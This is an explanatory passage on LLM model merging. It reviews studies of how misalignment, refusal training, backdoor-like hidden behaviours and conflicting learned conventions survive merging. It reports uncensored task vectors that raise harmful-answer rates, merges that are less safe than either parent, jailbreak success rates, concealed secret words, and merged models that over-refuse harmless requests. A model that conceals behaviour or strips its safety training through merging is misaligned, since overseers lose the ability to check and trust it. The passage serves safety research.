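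Some partners do remove both harms. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test without rescaling the partner's changes, which is how a developer would normally merge. The mathematics adapter gave the same result as before, but the retrieval adapter made the model so well behaved that even a 10% share of it eliminated both the broad and the narrow harm. The same adapter had shown the usual gap after rescaling, so its original changes were probably much larger than the misaligned copy's. A parent can evidently have more influence than its mixing weight suggests.

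All these merges used LoRA adapters, and merging every weight of fully fine-tuned models might give different results. A model judge scored the answers. It agreed well with a second judge, and it gave the same verdict as one human rater on 90% of 62 answers. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves, so the medical results are somewhat stronger evidence.

### Abilities that neither parent has

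Some abilities appear only when a single model trains on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with *activation oracles*, adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent learned to classify this activity, and the other learned to answer questions about hidden instructions given to another model. A third oracle trained on both tasks.

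The oracles had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained on. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, but the jointly trained oracle reached 23.7%. Zhou and Rodolà tried a range of mixing weights and several merging methods, including TIES, and the merged oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's success rate on this task, compared with 84% of its success rate on classification.

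The geometry of task vectors explains much of this failure. The merged model θ₀ + ατ₁ + βτ₂ lies on the plane that contains the base model and both parents, whatever mixing weights α and β the developer chooses. Joint training can move the weights off that plane. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the point on the plane closest to the joint oracle. That point captured only 37% of the squared length of the joint task vector for the Qwen3-8B oracles, and only 30% for Gemma-2-9B-IT. If Qwen's joint task vector were 10 units long, the closest merge would be 6.1 units from the base model and 7.9 units from the joint oracle.

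Giving each part of the network its own α and β raised the shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' task vectors didn't contain what was needed to raise them further. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, so interference was not the cause.

The missing component never produced a secret word when added alone to the base model. But when Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the closest merge, the success rate rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The ability depended on what joint training had added to the two separate skills.

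This argument doesn't prove that merging must fail. Networks with very different weights can behave alike, so a point on the plane could have the ability without being close to the joint oracle. The direct evidence is that none of the merges tested came near it. The result also covers only one ability, which is a skill rather than a disposition.

### An earlier test with shortcuts and memorized text

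Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) found in *Fuse to Forget* that merging preserves what the parent models share and weakens what only some of them learned, and suggested that this could be useful. They trained copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, and planted a different artificial shortcut in each copy's training data. For example, one special token might always mark a positive review and another a negative one. Every copy learned both the real task and its own shortcut.

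A model merged halfway between two copies with different shortcuts still judged reviews well but had lost both shortcuts. When the two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared one survived with a small drop in accuracy. Averaging six copies with different shortcuts removed nearly all of the shortcuts, and the merged model judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the copies did. Training one model on all six datasets together preserved most of the shortcuts, because nothing in the combined data contradicted them.

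They also merged a classifier biased by the writer's gender with one biased by the writer's age. Merging reduced the age bias, measured by the difference in predictions between groups, from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047, with almost no loss of accuracy. Joint training did slightly better on gender bias and worse on age bias. These biases are closer to dispositions than the planted shortcuts are.

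In another experiment, copies of GPT-2 memorized news articles, some of which were in every copy's training data. The table shows a likelihood ratio that is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorizes the text.

| Copies merged | Articles only one copy saw | Articles all copies saw | Joint training, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
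| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Merging two, three and four copies kept about 47%, 28% and 18% of the memorization of unshared articles, measured by the logarithm of this ratio. These figures are a little below the 1/N expected from simple dilution, and the decline is much more gradual than the collapse of emergent misalignment. The measure probably accounts for some of that difference, because likelihood shows weakened memories that a count of complete answers would miss.

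Zaman and colleagues suggest that copies use the same weights for shared knowledge and different weights for unshared knowledge. Their measurements only weakly support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weights that mattered overlapped by about 0.79 for the shared task and 0.68 for the different shortcuts. They also tested only BERT and GPT-2, and merged copies only by simple averaging.

### Blending inheritance

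Gilestro argues that averaging models brings back a problem that Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin objected that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross and soon disappear. Mendel's work resolved the problem for heredity by showing that hereditary factors pass on whole or not at all. Gilestro also states a proposition about when the problem matters for averaged models.

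The proposition concerns a child model that learns from n answers, drawn either from one randomly chosen parent or from the average of all N parents. Each parent independently has some rare habit with probability q, and a parent with the habit shows it in a share p of its answers. In both cases, the habit's expected share of the sample is q·p, so adding more parents to the average doesn't change it. If n·p is much smaller than 1, both methods also give nearly the same probability that the habit appears in the sample at all. Averaging makes the habit N times likelier to be present in the mixture but also N times rarer there, and these effects cancel.

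The same arithmetic applies when exactly one of three parents has the habit. The table shows the probability that the habit appears at least once in 100 sampled answers. The last row gives this probability if the child can keep each habit at the level of the parent that has it most strongly, which Gilestro calls a union.

| Source of the 100 answers | Habit in 1 of 1,000 of the parent's answers | Habit in 1 of 10 |
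|---|---|---|
| One parent chosen at random | 3.2% | 33% |
| Average of the three parents | 3.3% | 97% |
| Union | 9.5% | almost 100% |

Averaging is no better than picking a parent at random for the rare habit, but it is much safer for the common one because the result no longer depends on picking the right parent. The union is best in both cases, but it requires a way to tell which parent's habit is worth keeping.

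The proposition is about averaging answers, and Gilestro notes that it applies to averaging weights only by analogy. If only one copy has learned a tendency, averaging weights can weaken it considerably more than averaging answers would. An equal merge with a harmless partner left only about 1% of the broad misalignment, far less than the half of a trait that Jenkin feared would remain after each cross.

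The practical way to get a union of what the parents learned is routing, which keeps them separate and sends each question to the appropriate one. On deliberately hard tasks with a model of 7 billion weights, Gilestro found that the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50. Routing works for skills because a question about arithmetic clearly belongs to the arithmetic specialist, but there is no comparable way to pick out the questions that call for patience.

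### A virtue that one copy in three has learned

Suppose that, of the three copies with different caregivers, only the one with the warm caregiver learns to admit its mistakes. It admits them 80% of the time, and the other two admit theirs 5% of the time. Under the odds calculation, the average of all three copies admits its mistakes about 18% of the time, compared with the 30% that averaging the rates would give. If the other two copies admit their mistakes only 0.1% of the time, the merged model does so less than 2% of the time. If a second copy also reaches 80% and the third stays at 5%, the merged model admits its mistakes 49% of the time.

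Whether a disposition survives merging depends as much on the other copies as on how well the first copy learned it. Like Rahamim and colleagues' factual corrections, a virtue is more likely to survive if the base model already partly has it and the other copies' training doesn't change it.

Merging may narrow the range of situations where the copy applies a virtue before it removes the virtue itself. If the warm caregiver taught honesty only through broken toys, and the copy generalized this to honesty about everything, the merged learner might still admit to breaking toys but conceal other mistakes. This assumes that good tendencies behave like bad ones in a merge, which nobody seems to have tested. A chat model's earlier training already favours honesty, so its virtues may be easier to preserve than its vices.

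Giving the warm copy a larger mixing weight would also strengthen its bad habits, and RAM has the same drawback. Similarly, averaging weakens one caregiver's bad influence along with another's good one.

A merge is least likely to supply a lesson that none of the copies learned. Each copy has learned from only one kind of authority. A learner with experience of all three caregivers might conclude that people have different rules and that it should find out which ones apply. This lesson, like the oracle's ability to find secret words, might exist only in a model trained on all the experience together.

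## Does safety training survive merging?

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Refusing is a disposition. To refuse the right requests, a model must also recognize harm, which is closer to a skill. A model can refuse every request without recognizing harm in any of them, or accurately rate how dangerous each request is and still answer the most dangerous ones.

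Every copy of a chat model starts out with safety training, so it should survive merging better than a trait that only one copy has learned. But copies often lose some of this training before anyone merges them.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, producing 16 copies, and measured how often each refused harmful requests on seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the copies refused less often than the original models. Mathematics data lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instruction data lowered them by 26 to 44. Coding data cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3 4B's. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little.

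One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of what the network has learned, which other training easily overwrites. Coding examples, for instance, contain many answers and no refusals, so training on them does nothing to protect that part. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) relies on this explanation when it proposes repairing a fine-tuned model by copying the original model's refusal direction back into its weights. But Seth and colleagues cite other work that found the changes responsible for safety and for skill are harder to separate than this explanation implies.

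General tests can also miss the damage. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of answers that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96% on requests designed to elicit unfair lending. The same problem appeared in merges of misaligned copies, where the broad misbehaviour faded before the narrow harm.

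### Adding an unsafe expert to a safe model

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure how merging affects safety, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They merged safe general-purpose models with much less safe expert models. They scored each model by the share of its answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled safe.

They used TIES, a combination of DARE and TIES, and SLERP, which moves between two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They also compared ways of choosing the mixing weights. A grid search tried many settings and kept the one with the best accuracy in the expert's field. An evolutionary search called EvoMM instead used questions and answers that the experts had generated. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for the merges that used TIES.

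| | Mistral and MAmmoTH (science) | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM (biology) | Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest parent | 91.5 | 97.9 | 91.6 |
| Least safe parent | 64.8 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Grid search | 72.7 | 89.3 | 76.5 |
| EvoMM, expert data only | 61.6 | 79.8 | 49.1 |
| EvoMM, expert and safety data | 78.1 | 96.0 | 76.6 |

The results vary more than the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. With the grid search, the merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM stayed much closer to its safe parent than to its unsafe one. The odds calculation used earlier for misaligned copies predicts 87% for an equal mixture of the two, so this merge behaved roughly like a blend. For Mistral and MAmmoTH it predicts 82%, and the merge did worse. When EvoMM used only expert data, two of the three merges were less safe than their least safe parent. Dilution can't explain that,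 because one merge scored 61.6, which is lower than any average of its parents' scores, 91.5 and 64.8.

Hammoud and colleagues addressed this by treating safety as another skill for the search to preserve. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, gave these to the parent models, and kept one parent's refusal for each question. They then used EvoMM to search for mixing weights that made the merged model likely to reproduce both these refusals and the experts' answers. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the biology merge's share of safe answers rose from 79.8% to 96.0%, and its biology accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.6%.

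Part of that gain is due to the poor quality of the generated expert data. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced it with real biology questions, 89.7% of the merged model's answers were safe even without safety data. The remedy also needs at least one parent that refuses reliably, since the search can only preserve refusals that some parent gives.

### Merging as a repair

Other researchers have used merging to restore safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MergeAlign in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. They took Llama-3-8B, a model without chat or safety training, and two expert models that other researchers had made from it, one in medicine and one in finance. They added the task vector of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chat version, to each expert's task vector, with both mixing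 weights set to 1.

The merged models were about as safe as the chat model and lost little of their expertise. In medicine, 99.7% of the merged model's answers to one set of harmful prompts were safe. Thakkar and colleagues also trained the medical expert directly on human preferences. Its answers were safe 89.6% of the time when they trained all its weights and 81.5% when they used a LoRA adapter, and both versions scored lower in medicine than the merged model. The comparison somewhat favors the merged model, which inherits all of Meta's safety training, while the alternatives used one public dataset. But if a developer already has the chat model, MergeAlign needs very little computation and runs on an ordinary processor.

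MergeAlign also worked for a coding expert based on Qwen2.5, but it failed for a mathematics expert, which became worse at mathematics and less safe. Randomly dropping half the weight changes first, as in DARE, reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues used a simpler method: they fine-tuned a safe chat model on a task, then averaged the result with the original. This requires no safety data or further training, only a mixing weight, which they chose based on task performance. They tested three chat models on four tasks, with three training runs for each combination. The table shows some of the results.

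| Model and task | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Merged | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.949 |

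On this set of harmful requests, merging reduced harmful answers in 10 of the 12 combinations. The two exceptions were in tool use, where fine-tuning had not meaningfully reduced safety. The merged model also did the task at least as well as the fine-tuned one in nine of the 12.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only some of a model's layers. It trains two LoRA adapters on the same chat model, one for the task and one on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers. For each layer, it compares the task adapter's change with the difference between the chat model and its version before chat training. If the match is poor, it mixes in some of the safe adapter's layer, typically 20% to 30%. This affected roughly half of the layers.

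Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics raised its share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE lowered the share to 8.8%, below the original model's, and the mathematics score stayed at about 78%. Merging back with the original should restore only the safety that the original had, whereas merging with a model that has had extra safety training can add more. This requires one additional training run, although the developer can reuse the safe adapter for other tasks. The merge itself takes little compute, because the adapters contain only about 1% as many weights as the model.

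Djuhera and colleagues also retested merging back with the original model, with less success than Farn and colleagues. In Qwen2.5 7B, this merging reduced the mathematics score from 77.0% to 65.7%, while SafeMERGE raised it to 78.4%. But Djuhera and colleagues used a single mixing weight of 0.5, whereas Farn and colleagues chose the weight that suited each task.

A quick merge may not be enough to restore safety when fine-tuning has severely damaged it. Seth and colleagues made a safety task vector by training a copy on human preferences, then added it to damaged models, which took seconds. This raised the refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7% for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, but only from 13.6% to 68.0% for a copy of Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on coding. Repeating the coding copy's fine-tuning with a safeguard, which takes hours, gave a refusal rate of 89.0%. The original Llama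 3.1 8B refused only 80.3% of the time, so the repaired mathematics copy may have become too cautious.

### Which parents have the safety training

A little algebra explains how merging can both damage safety and restore it. Let θ₀ be a model before safety training, s the change that safety training makes, and e the change that turns a copy into an expert. Suppose the expert started from θ₀ and never had safety training. Mixing it with the safe model in shares of λ and 1 − λ gives

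θ₀ + λe + (1 − λ)s

so a larger share for the expert means less safety training. MergeAlign avoids this trade-off by adding both changes in full:

θ₀ + e + s

It risks interference instead, which may be what happened to the mathematics expert. Farn and colleagues' experts started from the safe model, so their weights were θ₀ + s + e. Merging one of them back with the safe model gives

θ₀ + s + λe

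Both parents contain s, so averaging preserves it completely. Only e shrinks, including the part of it that weakened refusals.

The useful part of e shrinks by the same factor, but near an optimum, halving a change can preserve three quarters of its benefit. By contrast, a tendency found in only one parent often weakens more than proportionally. If the fine-tuned copy answers 30% of harmful requests and the original answers 0.1%, the odds calculation gives about 2% for an equal merge.

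The studies also use different baselines. Hammoud and colleagues reported how much safety their merged models lost compared with the safe model. Compared with OpenBioLLM, their grid-search merge raised the share of safe answers from 48.3% to 89.3%, which would count as a successful repair. Farn and colleagues reported how much safety merging restored compared with the damaged copy, although their merged reasoning model still gave five times as many harmful answers as the original Llama.

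In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models by adding one of two task vectors to a chat model at different mixing weights. One vector came from a copy trained on mathematics, and the other came from an uncensored copy, whose makers had removed its refusals. The table shows how often the task arithmetic merges gave harmful answers to a sample of 50 harmful requests. At a mixing weight of 1, the merged model is the trained copy itself.

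| Mixing weight | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, uncensored | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Mistral 7B, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 30% | 8% | 24% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 52% | 6% | 30% | 64% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 66% | 4% | 42% | 58% | 68% |

In Qwen and Llama, harm rose steadily with the uncensored copy's share. The mathematics copy did not increase harm and even seemed to reduce it, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that reduction to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral refused less before merging, and both partners made it worse. The choice of partner mattered much more than the choice of merging method, since the four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another on the full set of 400 requests.

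These figures are for direct harmful requests. Ma and colleagues also tested merged models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. A merge of Gemma 2 9B with a mathematics copy gave harmful answers to 2% of direct requests but 60% of jailbreaks. The original Gemma gave harmful answers to 64% of jailbreaks, so merging did not cause this weakness. Llama 3.1 8B merges that scored similarly on direct requests gave harmful answers to only 22% to 24% of jailbreaks. Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, as did Djuhera and colleagues, so both groups' repaired models may be less robust than their scores suggest.

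The algebra suggests adding an untouched copy of the learner to the merge of the three caregivers' copies. If one caregiver weakened good habits the learner already had, the untouched copy and the other two would help restore them. But the untouched copy would also dilute everything the caregivers taught.

### When refusal overwrites recognition

So far the safe parents have all had the same kind of safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged, in equal shares, two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a very small chat model, with different kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of both copies. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards.

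| Model | Correct harm grades | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

With every method, the merged model kept 92% to 97% of the refusing copy's refusal rate but at most 17% of the grading copy's accuracy. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

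If the four levels were equally common, guessing would get about 25% of the grades right. The merged models scored much lower, which suggests that they had mostly stopped giving grades rather than that they were grading badly. They might therefore still have some ability to recognize harm that doesn't show in their answers.

The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the copies had not simply learned opposite things. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that conflicts between weights hardly predict which merges fail, and that incompatibility between the copies' internal representations predicts failure much better.

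Choudhary and colleagues instead blame the difference in size. The refusing copy was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading copy on about 9,000, and the refusing copy's changes were four to five times larger in every layer. When the two copies had changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusing copy's change was larger 73.5% of the time. This seriously handicaps the grading copy under TIES, which favours large changes.

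Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new refusing copy on only 9,000 examples and repeating the merges. Grading accuracy still didn't exceed 10.5% with averaging, SLERP or TIES, so the amount of data can't be the whole cause. With DARE and TIES combined, accuracy reached only 20.0%, and refusals fell to 29.2%, back to the original model's level. This merge had lost most of both abilities, although the researchers describe the result as a reversal. The cleanest test would be to merge the original copies after scaling their task vectors to the same size, which they have not yet done.

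Plain averaging also gave a result that the local argument can't explain. One parent refused 88% of the disguised requests and the other refused 0.8%. The odds calculation predicts that an equal merge of the two would refuse about 20%, but the merged model refused 81%. The copies had probably moved too far from the original model for the approximation to hold.

One caregiver might be strict, while another teaches the learner to judge how serious each misdeed is. If the strict caregiver corrected the learner thirty times as often, the merged learner might keep the strictness and lose the judgment, even with equal mixing weights. A developer can compare the sizes of the task vectors before merging, but the repeat experiment suggests that matching those sizes may not be enough.

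### Hidden behaviours

Some models contain a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular signal, so ordinary tests miss it. Averaging such a model with parent models that lack the behaviour often weakens it, as it does other changes found in only one parent. The best evidence for this is indirect. Zaman and colleagues planted shortcuts in copies of BERT that also depended on special signals, and averaging the copies largely removed them. Averaging offers less protection if several parents share the hidden behaviour or if the parent that has it gets a large weight in the average.

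*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden behaviours in CLIP image models are largely separate from the models' normal abilities. The researchers estimated the part of the weight change that produced the behaviour and subtracted it, which removed about 98% or more of the behaviour and preserved 95% to 99% of ordinary accuracy. This fits the idea of weight disentanglement, since a hidden behaviour has its own inputs. But the experiments did not test averaging, and subtraction requires examples of the signal that triggers the behaviour or a good reconstruction of it.

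Testing each parent separately doesn't guarantee a safe merge either. Two of the merges in Hammoud and colleagues' study were less safe than any of their parent models, although nobody had tampered with them. Ma and colleagues also cite research on parent models deliberately designed to make a merge unsafe.

Inspecting the weights helps only with familiar problems. Ma and colleagues compared task vectors with the directions in which an uncensored copy differed from its original. This measure easily distinguished that copy from ones trained on mathematics or code, but it missed another uncensored copy made by a different kind of training. Merging that second copy into Qwen raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to 47%. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing merged models on tasks that combine abilities, rather than one ability at a time. For safety,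 this means repeating the safety tests on the merged model.

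## What happens when copies have learned contradictory lessons?

Suppose the strict caregiver teaches one copy to report every broken rule, and the permissive caregiver teaches another to leave small breaches unreported. A single model can't do both when it faces the same small breach in the same circumstances. As Gilestro points out, the merged model must depart from what at least one copy learned, however the developer combines the weights. Gilestro calls a learned way of answering a whole class of questions a *convention*.

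If two copies contradict each other on a share c of the questions, and a tester scores the merged model once by each copy's standard, the model's average score can't exceed 1 − c/2. For example, contradictions on 40% of the questions limit the average to 80%. The same limit applies to joint training. A model could reach this limit by following one copy's convention throughout, but merged models often score much lower.

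The odds calculation used earlier shows one way this can happen. Suppose each copy gives its own answer almost 99% of the time, a third answer 1% of the time, and the other copy's answer only 0.001% of the time. If we multiply the two copies' probabilities for each answer, take the square roots and rescale them to total 100%, the third answer gets 61% and each copy's own answer gets 19%. The merged model therefore usually gives an answer that each copy gave only 1% of the time.

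### Separating conflict from distance

Copies that learn contradictory lessons may also end up far apart in their weights, so either the contradiction or the distance could cause a merge to fail. Gilestro tried to separate the two causes with small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights had a barrier of 0.04, and matching their hidden units reduced it to 0.001. Two networks trained on contradictory labels for the same images had a barrier of 0.502, and matching reduced it only to 0.497. The procedure may have missed a better match, so 0.497 is an upper limit on the barrier that would remain after the best possible matching.

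The merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of classes with contradictory labels rose. Random guessing among ten classes would give 0.10, so the merged network was not just switching between the copies' answers.

Gilestro then trained pairs of networks separately on lessons that did not contradict each other. Each network was trained only on the classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the base network's training. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but the average of the two networks scored 0.955 however long they had trained apart.

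Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught two copies to sort lists in opposite directions when the request didn't specify one. At full conflict, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. The parents' scores were low too, so the drop was smaller than in the image classifiers, but it occurred in every run. Copies trained on unrelated skills merged without harm, and training them for 12 passes through the data instead of one raised the merged model's score from 0.76 to 0.95.

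Contradictory training can also do broad damage inside one model. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes experiments in which language models learned 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. The models could often learn new facts that were consistent with the old ones without losing what they knew, but facts that contradicted the old ones destroyed existing knowledge at every model size tested. If two caregivers teach contradictory lessons about broken rules, the conflict might therefore damage the lessons they agree on, whether the developer merges the copies or trains one model on both upbringings.

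### When long training does harm by itself

Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions break merges, but goes too far in also concluding that distance does not. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image tasks and copies of the language model T5 on seven language tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the T5 copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while merged accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 points with every method except plain averaging. Plain averaging didn't decline, but it did worse overall. The losses were often larger for LoRA adapters, reaching 9.9 points for T5 and more than 16 for CLIP with TIES.

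Horoi and colleagues attribute the worse merges that follow longer training to memorization. Copies learn typical examples early, and later training mostly fits unusual or mislabelled ones. They measured how much a CLIP model's confidence about an example depended on having trained on that example. For hard examples this rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed near zero. Of the examples that the separate copies got right but the merged models got wrong, more than half were among the hardest 30%. But removing hard examples from the training data made the merges worse, so they recommend stopping training earlier. A TIES merge of T5 copies reached 77.0% accuracy when the copies stopped after an average of 269 steps, compared with 72.2% when they trained for 2,048.

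If character works the same way, a habit that a copy learned from many similar incidents should survive a merge better than a lesson from one exceptional incident.

The effect of long training also depends on the merging method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five specialists based on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained each specialist for up to five times as long as it took to reach its best score on held-out examples. By the end, plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points on ordinary tasks. TIES improved with longer training, by 2.5 to 8.7 points at its best. Horoi and colleagues had found the opposite for TIES, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their own larger models and larger adapters explain the difference.

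The experiment also covers a disposition, because one of the specialists had learned to refuse harmful requests. With plain averaging, the largest model's refusal rate was 25.5% at the normal training length and 6.0% at five times that length. With TIES, it was 53.5% at the normal length and 68.5% at three times that length.

Two differences could explain why Gilestro found no such harm. Gilestro merged two copies at a time, while the other two groups merged five to eight, which caused more dilution. Gilestro's language tasks were also generated by fixed rules, so they contained few odd examples to memorize. The evidence suggests that long separate training usually lowers a merged model's accuracy somewhat, and that a direct contradiction can make it lose nearly all its accuracy on the disputed questions.

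*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that copies trained by reinforcement learning merge with less conflict than copies trained in other ways, whatever the merging method. It attributes this partly to each copy learning from its own attempts. A copy that imitates somebody else's answers may pick up their conventions along with the skill, whereas rewarding a copy for its own successful answers puts less pressure on it to change how it answers. Averaging may still dilute the changes made by reinforcement learning, as Yuan and colleagues found, because it can shrink a change even when no other change conflicts with it.

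### Predicting the damage

If contradiction is the main danger, a developer should be able to detect it by asking both parents the same questions. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of LoRA adapters from 13 training set-ups, each run three times. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, others had trained on the same prompts with the same convention, and the rest had trained for different lengths of time on unrelated tasks. Gilestro measured the damage as the merged model's loss of accuracy compared with giving each task to the parent trained on it.

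The share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by damage. When Gilestro predicted each set-up from the others, the correlation was still about 0.35 to 0.40. Counting only disagreements in which both parents were confident should have excluded cases where one parent simply didn't know the answer, but it raised the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.46.

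Similarity between the parents' weight changes had almost no correlation with the damage (0.03) once Gilestro included pairs that shared prompts without conflict. Before those pairs were added, the correlation was 0.60, with more similar parents merging worse, and similarity seemed to be a better predictor than disagreement. That result was misleading because contradictory parents had trained on the same prompts, which made their weight changes similar even though they learned opposite answers. The experiment is too small to show that disagreement predicts damage significantly better than the other measures do, but it shows how easily a study can mistake shared training data for conflict.

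Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, also found that measurements of the weights failed to predict how new pairs would interact. They added pairs of task vectors to a base model and compared the scores it gave to possible next words with a simple prediction:

predicted score = score with A alone + score with B alone − base model's score

Interaction between the two vectors was measured by how far the merged model's output was from this prediction, relative to its distance from the base model's output. On coding prompts, a coding vector interacted 6.0 percentage points more with a safety vector than with a mathematics vector. On mathematics prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points. The same two copies can therefore combine with little interaction on one subject but not on another.

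Before training copies on summarization and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which of the new pairs would interact more. All eight comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but the predictions did no better than chance on coding and mathematics prompts. Copies can interact without having learned contradictory lessons. Two copies trained on the same task interacted more than any other pair, at 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for coding and mathematics. Adding their vectors applies the same lesson twice, which doesn't double the effect.

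The choice of tasks to combine can matter more than the merging method. Cao and colleagues merged copies of a model that had each been trained on one of eight standard language tests. They tried five methods, and accuracy tended to drop on the same tests with all of them. For Qwen2.5 7B, four of the methods reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews only from 96.0% to about 94%, but reduced accuracy on WNLI, a two-answer test, from 78.9% to between 17% and 23%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The merged models may have been answering according to another test's convention, though Cao and colleagues did not check this.

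They explain such failures geometrically. For a given question, each specialist has an internal state, which is a point in a space with d dimensions. If the specialists' points lie up to Δ apart, the squared distance from a compromise to the furthest specialist can be as large as

Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

even when the compromise is the best available. Two copies always lie on a line, so d = 1 and the result is Δ²/4, because the best compromise is halfway between them. Three copies at equal distances from one another form a triangle, so d = 2 and the result is Δ²/3. By this measure, three caregivers who all disagree are harder to reconcile than two.

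### Six generations of merging

If a developer merges copies repeatedly, conflicts between them could do harm at every merge. Gilestro started three lineages from one base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of skills it had learned before. The six skills included answering science questions, completing everyday scenarios and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each lineage learned them in a different order, so at first a lineage could gain many skills it lacked by merging with another, but by the end all three had learned the same six.

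The table shows the final accuracy over all six skills, averaged over three runs.

| Merging policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge for two generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

A single model taught all six skills also reached 0.80, so merging did not raise the final score. It did help early on, when lineages with optional merging scored 0.68 and those that never merged scored 0.60. For three generations, lineages that had to merge with another lineage did about as well as those that never merged, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages with optional merging rejected 44% of merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth.

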